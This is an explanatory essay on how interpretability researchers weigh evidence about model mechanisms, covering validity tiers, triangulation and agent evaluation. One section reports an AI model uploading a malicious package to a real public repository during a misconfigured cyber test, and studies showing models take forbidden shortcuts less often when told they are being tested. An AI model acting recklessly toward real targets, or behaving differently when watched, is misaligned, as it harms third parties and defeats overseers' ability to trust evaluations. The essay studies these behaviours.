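The results for the last two rules are too close to show which is better. Inaccurate predictions did far more harm than using a second-best rule, so an investigator's time may be better spent working out what each mechanism predicts. The variance score's main advantage is speed. With 100 mechanisms and 200 experiments, it took about 10 microseconds, compared with 58 milliseconds for information gain. Both times are negligible next to the time a patching experiment takes.

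Guo also tested the rules on small image classifiers with planted shortcuts. After one experiment, the variance rule identified the hidden mechanism 88.7% of the time, compared with 62.0% for a rule that chose the change expected to give the classifier the highest accuracy. In both tests, the list of mechanisms was complete, which is rarely true for language models.

Working agents tend to use rougher rules. The agent in *Second-Order Problem Solving for Recursive Self-Improvement in Formal Verification* (2026), which diagnoses faults in a system for writing computer-checked proofs, looks at existing logs first and generates new data only if it has to. It looks for a feasible check whose possible results would change its plan or separate the remaining explanations. Before running the check, it must write down which result would distinguish those explanations, and it doesn't count a crashed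 script as evidence against a hypothesis. An interpretability agent could follow all of these rules without knowing any likelihood ratios.

### Why agreement with human experts is a weak test

Researchers often test an interpretability agent by checking whether it reaches the same explanations as published work. Haklay and colleagues did this for six circuits, using GPT-5 to match the agent's descriptions to the human ones. The agent did fairly well, but so did a simpler system in which the same model received a fixed batch of results and explained them straight away. The agent's extra experiments therefore added little to its score, and comparing final answers can't show whether they made its reasoning sounder.

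The published explanation may be the weaker one. Earlier work had labelled one head in a Pythia model a "previous-token" head, meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent disagreed, and when Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them.

A more serious problem is that the agent may already know the answer. When the team asked Claude Opus 4.1 about GPT-2's name circuit without giving it any results, it listed the heads and their published roles. For other tasks, it could guess a plausible mechanism. The agent is then likely to agree with the experts whether or not it learned anything from its experiments, so agreement is weak evidence that it investigated well, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. For the same reason, an agent's verdict and the paper it remembers shouldn't count as two independent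 findings.

To test how much memory explained the results, the team mixed the tools' outputs with randomly shuffled versions of them. Accuracy on the name circuit barely changed until the shuffled part exceeded 70% of the mix, then fell sharply, so the agent was using the evidence to some extent. Its good performance at lower noise levels could have come from memory or from patterns still visible through the noise.

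Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no human explanation. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output, so an agent that groups heads by function should put interchangeable heads together. On a scale from −1 to 1, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18 across the five tasks tested, the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and the human experts' scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The test checks whether the groups are sensible, but not whether the agent has described them correctly. Models with planted behaviours, as in *AuditBench* and *Pando*, make it possible to check the descriptions too.

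### How one developer weighs internal evidence

AI developers have to weigh internal against behavioural evidence when they assess their own models. The most detailed example from 2026 is an investigation published in September by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. During a cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The model had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, and the investigators wanted to know whether that belief explained its actions.

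| Evidence | Main result for Mythos 5 | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | It identified evidence as real in only 1% of its actions | Models leave out some of what influences them |
| Follow-up questions | It admitted possible real harm in 13% of answers, and in 27% if told the answer was private | The wording changes the answers |
| Rerunning edited transcripts | Signs that the target was real changed what it wrote but not what it did | The edits may be unrealistic |
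| Activations | Weak signs that its statements were more confident than its internal state | The tools can invent content |

In July, Anthropic concluded, mainly from the written reasoning, that Claude attacked real targets because it thought they were part of the exercise. In September, it regretted making such a strong claim based on what the model said it believed. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence piece by piece judged 79% of it to be real. Anthropic now attributes the model's behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness.

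The reruns seem to be the strongest evidence against the July explanation, because they are interventions. If the model acted as it did because it believed the target was simulated, signs of a real target should have changed its actions. When the model was about to commit to its plan, such signs led it to write that the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Only an unambiguous message that the target was on the public internet made it drop the original plan.

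Anthropic says it generally trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This is sensible when nobody has measured the other methods' error rates, but it fits this case poorly because the question was whether the model's own account was reliable. Anthropic acknowledges that reruns and internal tools are especially useful here because they don't depend on that account.

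The investigators used one tool that describes activations in a paragraph of text and another that measures how closely they resemble the activations that usually precede a given word. They treated agreement between the two as meaningful evidence that the model had encoded a concept. But both tools read the same activations, and neither shows that the model used the concept. Anthropic gave the internal evidence a modest role in its conclusions, which it presented in a colour-coded table based on subjective judgement instead of a formal rule. It rated two of the behavioural concerns about Mythos 5 red, the most serious colour, and the internal evidence orange.

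The difference between encoding and use also matters for system cards, the reports developers publish about new models. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says that the model's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this awareness has only modestly affected behaviour. For the November card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic tried to measure the connection between awareness and behaviour. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each test transcript, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connect awareness of the test to a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that level, but that the card gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

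A direct experiment can estimate how much telling a model that it is being tested changes its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the related model Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat, then added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. Its rate of taking the forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 hardly changed (57% and 53%). The experiment compares the model's behaviour with and without the information, which reading activations cannot do. But it was a quick test of one task with an unusually blunt hint, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other tasks.

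## Graded verdicts instead of a single number

Anthropic summed up its evidence about Mythos 5 in colours instead of a probability. Some interpretability researchers think grading is better in principle, because a single number hides which kinds of evidence are missing. The most detailed proposal is the framework on the website Mechanistic Validity, for judging claims that a certain part of a model performs a certain computation. The site's developers, who don't name themselves on its main pages, last updated the outline on 16 May 2026. The assessment of probing mentioned earlier comes from the same site.

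### Five types of validity

The framework has about 27 criteria, grouped under five questions.

| Type of validity | Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Is the thing named a coherent concept? | Nobody has stated what would count against calling a head a "name mover" |
| Measurement | Is the instrument trustworthy? | A score of 0.48 looks good until a random baseline reaches 0.44 |
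| Internal | Does the component really do the computation? | Switching it off also damages unrelated tasks |
| External | Does the finding hold elsewhere? | The researchers tried only one set of prompts |
| Interpretive | Does the description go beyond the evidence? | "World model" for a board position that is merely decodable |

Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* argues against a summary score because these failures need different remedies. A vague concept needs a better definition, and a result from one set of prompts needs replication, but claims with either problem could get the same score. Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* adds that researchers shouldn't be able to upgrade a claim by collecting more evidence of one kind. Certainty factors allowed this when ten probes on neighbouring layers combined to 0.98.

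Barez and colleagues also recommend several separate scores. One is necessity, the share of a model's performance that disappears when researchers switch a component off. If the logit difference falls from 4 to 1, necessity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. They advise researchers to repeat an analysis with several random seeds and report the fragile findings along with the stable ones.

### The tiers and their order

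Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* defines five tiers. A claim must meet all the requirements of its own tier and of every tier below.

| Tier | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| 1. Proposed | A precise, falsifiable claim and at least one measurement |
| 2. Causally suggestive | Disrupting the component changes the behaviour more than disrupting a random set of the same size |
| 3. Mechanistically supported | The component is also enough to produce the behaviour, affects it more than other behaviours, and does so consistently |
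| 4. Triangulated | Methods with different ways of failing agree, and the mechanism appears on new prompts or in another model size |
| 5. Validated (within scope) | Every component's function is known, and a new quantitative prediction has come true |

Two further verdicts are not part of this order. A claim is "underdetermined" if the evidence fits a rival explanation about equally well, and "disconfirmed" if a prediction failed or the result was an artefact. Each verdict also includes the strongest evidence, the weakest evidence, the main gap and the scope of the claim.

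The site's pages disagree on the order of the tiers. *The Five Validity Types* puts Triangulated below Mechanistically supported, but Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 3* puts it one tier above. The table's order is almost certainly the intended one, since the requirements for Triangulated include those for Mechanistically supported. *The Five Validity Types* also says that no published work is Validated, while Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* lists two claims about toy models as Validated. Anyone who reports one of these tiers should therefore also list the requirements the claim met.

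### What counts as triangulation

Triangulation means supporting one claim with methods that fail in different ways. According to Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 4*, two variants of patching amount to replication, because both rely on the same assumptions about interventions. Comparing a patching result with an analysis of the model's weights would count as triangulation, since the weights can be studied without running the model. In the running example, attribution and circuit tracing wouldn't count as two methods if they used the same gradients.

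Researchers must also report how far the methods' circuits overlap and identify the robust core, the components that every method found. In an invented example on the site, patching finds 26 attention heads and weight analysis finds 24. The two methods share 20 of the 30 distinct heads, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.67. The same page treats values above 0.6 as strong agreement and those below 0.3 as a warning, whereas Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion C5 — Convergent Validity* sets a pass mark of 0.5 for circuits of up to 20 components.

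These thresholds mean little without the size of the circuits. In GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, two random sets of 26 heads would have an index of about 0.10, but two random sets of 72 would have an index of about 0.33 and would not trigger the warning.

The index can also depend on how researchers break ties. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained small transformers to choose the next step of a logical proof, including sparse models with most weights fixed at zero. They compared the ten top-scoring attention heads in an ordinary model and a sparse one. The overlap was high when they broke ties with a fixed rule, but fell sharply when they broke ties at random. Comparing groups of connections instead of heads gave low overlap, sometimes close to chance. This experiment compared two models rather than two methods,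 but a fixed tie-breaking rule could inflate agreement between methods in the same way. An automated audit by Lan and colleagues checks for this problem. When they tried it on a toy explanation of GPT-2's name circuit, the explanation met most of the criteria but failed on ties and on stability across random starts.

When the framework's developers looked for the circuit that matches verbs to subjects, weight analysis and edge attribution patching gave circuits with almost no components in common. They report this triangulation failure and treat it as a result to investigate, instead of presenting only one method's circuit.

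### Induction heads and the name circuit

Induction heads are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. If a text contains "Mary Smith" and later "Mary", an induction head finds the token that followed the first "Mary" and copies it. An earlier head supplies information about which token preceded each one. The site's *Case Study* on induction heads gives this account of them a verdict of Triangulated and calls it the strongest in the field. Researchers have confirmed six predictions, including that the heads' weights copy tokens, that removing the heads damages copying, and that the heads appear during an abrupt change in training. A fault in patching couldn't explain the results from weights and training.

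However, the verdict is generous by the framework's own rules. Tier 3 requires calibration against a published reference point, which the case study marks as only partly done. Since partial passes don't count, a strict reading would leave the claim at tier 2.

Older evidence also suggests that the two-head account is incomplete. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* replaced the activations that an explanation treats as irrelevant and measured how much of the model's performance remained. In a small model, the simple account explained only 35% of the loss, the measure of prediction error. A more general account, which let information reach the heads by other routes, explained 89%. These results count against the claim that the mechanism needs exactly two components, but not against the claim that induction heads copy repeated text.

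The *Case Study* on GPT-2 small's circuit for the name task (indirect object identification) gives the circuit a lower verdict of Causally suggestive, approaching Mechanistically supported. When researchers replaced the activations of everything outside the circuit's 26 heads with averages, it kept 87% of the model's preference for the correct name, but it kept less than 50% under other replacement methods. The case study found no confidence interval for the 87% and no systematic test of whether removing the circuit also damages other tasks. Other circuits reproduce the behaviour about equally well.

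*Verdict Tier 4* nevertheless lists the robust core of this circuit as Triangulated, because a manual analysis and two automatic methods all found it. But the manual analysis relied mainly on patching, ACDC prunes by patching, and the third method uses gradients to estimate the effects of patching. By the site's own definition, their agreement looks more like replication than triangulation.

### Traits and methods

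In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to check whether measurements agree because of the trait or because of the method. The researcher measures at least two traits with at least two methods and puts all the correlations in one matrix.

Suppose an investigator scores many test models on how much their answers depend on the user's opinion and on the order of the options. Attribution and patching each produce both scores, with these invented correlations across models:

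| | Attribution, opinion | Attribution, order | Patching, opinion | Patching, order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution, opinion | 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Attribution, order | 0.70 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Patching, opinion | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Patching, order | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1 |

The two tools' opinion scores have a correlation of 0.30, which gives little support to either tool because the correlation is almost as high, at 0.25, when the tools measure different traits. The two scores from each tool have a correlation of 0.70, so a model that scores high on one trait tends to score high on the other because the same tool produced both scores. If each score is a sum of independent parts, 25% of its variance is common to all four scores, 45% comes from the tool, 5% is specific to the trait, and the remaining 25% is noise.

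These tools would pass the formula on the site, which requires only that 0.30 exceed 0.25, but would fail the stricter comparison with 0.70 used in the example beside it. Li and Subramani's component circuits had the same problem, varying more with the method than with the task.

Investigators can fill in the matrix only if they also study a second trait, which few do. The case study has only one comparison for the name circuit, an estimated overlap of 0.61 between patching and weight analysis, and nothing to judge it against.

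### Staged procedures

Tiers grade evidence that already exists, while other proposals set out the order in which to collect it. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) proposes five stages: state the hypotheses in advance, extract candidate features, test them by intervention, test them under changed conditions, and measure how well they work in use.

Munigety ran all five stages on GPT-2's name task. An autoencoder found features that responded strongly to particular names. Removing one of these features reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 0.7 logits, but the model still answered correctly on 98% of prompts with fifteen of them removed. More selective features tended to have weaker causal effects (correlation −0.56). When the prompts changed, the features kept responding to the names but lost much of their effect on the answer. An investigator who stopped after the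 second stage would have badly overrated these features.

In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud proposes Predict-Intervene-Validate, a procedure for populations of models. The researcher first predicts which unseen models have a mechanism, then intervenes on it, then checks whether the claim holds in a new setting without retuning. In a test on small recurrent networks, 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses failed thresholds that Bugaud had fixed beforehand. For the mechanism Bugaud tested in full, the blind predictions on 300 new models had a hit rate of 92%, and 97.8% of the positive predictions were correct. If half the models had the mechanism, the likelihood ratio of a positive prediction would be 0.978/0.022, or about 44. The procedure produces the kind of error rates that researchers need to pool evidence, but only for mechanisms they can study in hundreds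 of models.

Lin and Liu (2026) ask for less in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. Researchers would have to say whether their claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, and list its identification assumptions, which are the conditions under which a result establishes a causal claim. For patching, one such assumption is that the patch doesn't activate a normally dormant parallel route. Researchers would also have to test at least one assumption or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusion changes if the assumptions fail.

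None of the ten papers Lin and Liu read closely had a section on these assumptions. They also report none in another 30 papers, but this is weak evidence because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. Depending on the coding rule, 19 to 26 of those 30 papers used a measure such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions behind it.

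Lin and Liu expect some researchers to object that interpretability is engineering, or that formal rules are premature. They reply that the rule covers only papers that make causal claims and doesn't impose a particular theory of causation. They concede that such sections could become boilerplate, and suggest that reviewers look for real tests.

### When varied evidence doesn't help

Triangulation rests on the idea that, other things being equal, more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly. Philosophers call this the variety-of-evidence thesis. Bovens and Hartmann found in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* that it isn't always true.

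In their model, an instrument is reliable with probability r. A reliable instrument always reports correctly, and an unreliable one gives a positive report at random with probability a, whatever the truth. For a single testable consequence of the hypothesis, two positive reports from one instrument support the hypothesis more than one report from each of two independent instruments whenever

(1 − a)(1 − r) > ½

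Suppose the instruments test H directly and a and r are both 0.2, which makes the left side 0.64. Two positive reports from one instrument have a likelihood ratio of (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2²)/(0.8 × 0.2²) = 7.25. One positive report from each of two independent instruments gives a ratio of ((0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2)/(0.8 × 0.2))² = 5.06. An unreliable instrument seldom gives two positive reports in a row, so the repetition is good evidence that the instrument works.

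In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier object to treating an unreliable instrument as random. They assume that such an instrument has a fixed bias and always gives the same answer, which is positive with probability a. A second report from the same instrument then adds nothing.

| With a prior of 0.2, a second positive report comes from | Random errors | Fixed bias |
|---|---|---|
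| The same instrument | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| An independent instrument | 0.56 | 0.56 |

A fixed bias seems closer to the errors most interpretability tools make. A tracer with a gradient artefact will produce the same error every time it runs on the same prompt. Random errors are a better model of noise from sampling prompts, where repeating the analysis on new samples helps.

Claveau and Grenier found that, even with fixed biases, testing different consequences of a hypothesis can be worse than testing one consequence twice. For example, suppose each consequence is 50% likely if the hypothesis is true and 10% likely if it is false, and r and a are both 0.5. Two positive reports from the same instrument have a likelihood ratio of 1.67 if they test one consequence, but 1.47 if they test two different ones. Two such consequences will rarely both hold, so a biased instrument becomes the more likely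 explanation for the reports. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the variety-of-evidence thesis is at best a rule of thumb.

In *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, Stegenga (2009) raises the more practical objection that different methods usually disagree. Clinical experience suggested that influenza spreads by close contact, while mathematical models and some animal studies suggested that it could travel through the air. Health authorities still had to choose masks for hospital staff. British guidance cited the "balance of evidence" without explaining how anyone had weighed it. In such cases, Stegenga argues, advice to use several methods is "worse than useless" because using several methods causes the problem.

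Agreement between methods can also mislead. Stegenga cites a disputed case in which several ways of preparing bacteria for electron microscopy all showed a structure that biologists now consider an artefact. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) reports a similar case in interpretability, from examining whether models' explanations of themselves draw on the internal states they describe. Three kinds of internal evidence, including attribution and recoverable representations, looked positive, but each failed a control designed for its particular weakness.

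*Robust and Discordant Evidence* (2022) replies to Stegenga with a case from clinical research and defends robustness as an aim of inquiry. In *Against methodological gambling*, Trpin recommends triangulating but withholding judgement when the methods conflict. Trpin shows that this has a higher expected utility, for a scientist who doesn't know which method to trust, than an earlier form of triangulation that always picks an answer. The "underdetermined" verdict would similarly let an investigator withhold judgement. Stegenga's complaint that nobody can combine conflicting results is too strong where error rates are known. In the running example, the investigator could still give H a probability of 0.51 when tracing disagreed with the other two tools.

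### What a tier leaves out

In the running example, H's tier may not reflect how strong the evidence is. If the investigator never checked the traced path by intervention, H stays at Proposed whether the three findings give it a probability of 0.64 or a clean artefact test raises that to 0.89. Yet a positive result from an ablation experiment with a hit rate of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.4 could lift H to the second tier, although the result's likelihood ratio is only 1.5.

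One could defend the framework by saying that a tier records which tests a claim has passed, while 0.89 depends on invented rates. That is a good reason to report the tier next to the probability, but a weaker reason to leave the probability out, since an investigator who avoids numbers still has to weigh the evidence somehow.

Requiring every test also makes the framework strict. The first four tiers have 15 requirements in total. If a true claim had an independent 95% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all 15 only 46% of the time. The developers accept that most claims will fall short and regard a partial verdict as a normal, publishable result.

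The robust core is an intersection, so it can't be larger than the smallest set any method finds. If one method finds 26 heads and another finds only five of them, the core has five heads and the Jaccard index is 0.19. The site would treat this as a warning, even if the second method were just more cautious. It also calls for reporting the components that only one method found and the overlap at several thresholds, which would show the difference in size between the two sets. It gives no rule for how much to believe in the 21 heads that only the first method found.

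The hardest problem is that a decision still requires a probability. In the fifth stage, Munigety considers a monitor for a system that drafts replies to customers, and assumes that a missed error costs $50 and a false alarm $0.42. Flagging a reply is then worthwhile if the probability of an error exceeds 0.42/50.42, or about 0.8%, but a tier can't be compared with that threshold.

Tiers could become useful for decisions if researchers calibrated them, like any other tool, on claims about models with planted behaviours. If 60 of 100 true claims reached the Triangulated tier and only 5 of 100 false ones did, a Triangulated verdict would have a likelihood ratio of 12 and would raise the probability of H from 0.2 to 0.75. The investigator would use this ratio instead of the ratios for the separate findings, because multiplying by both would count the same evidence twice.
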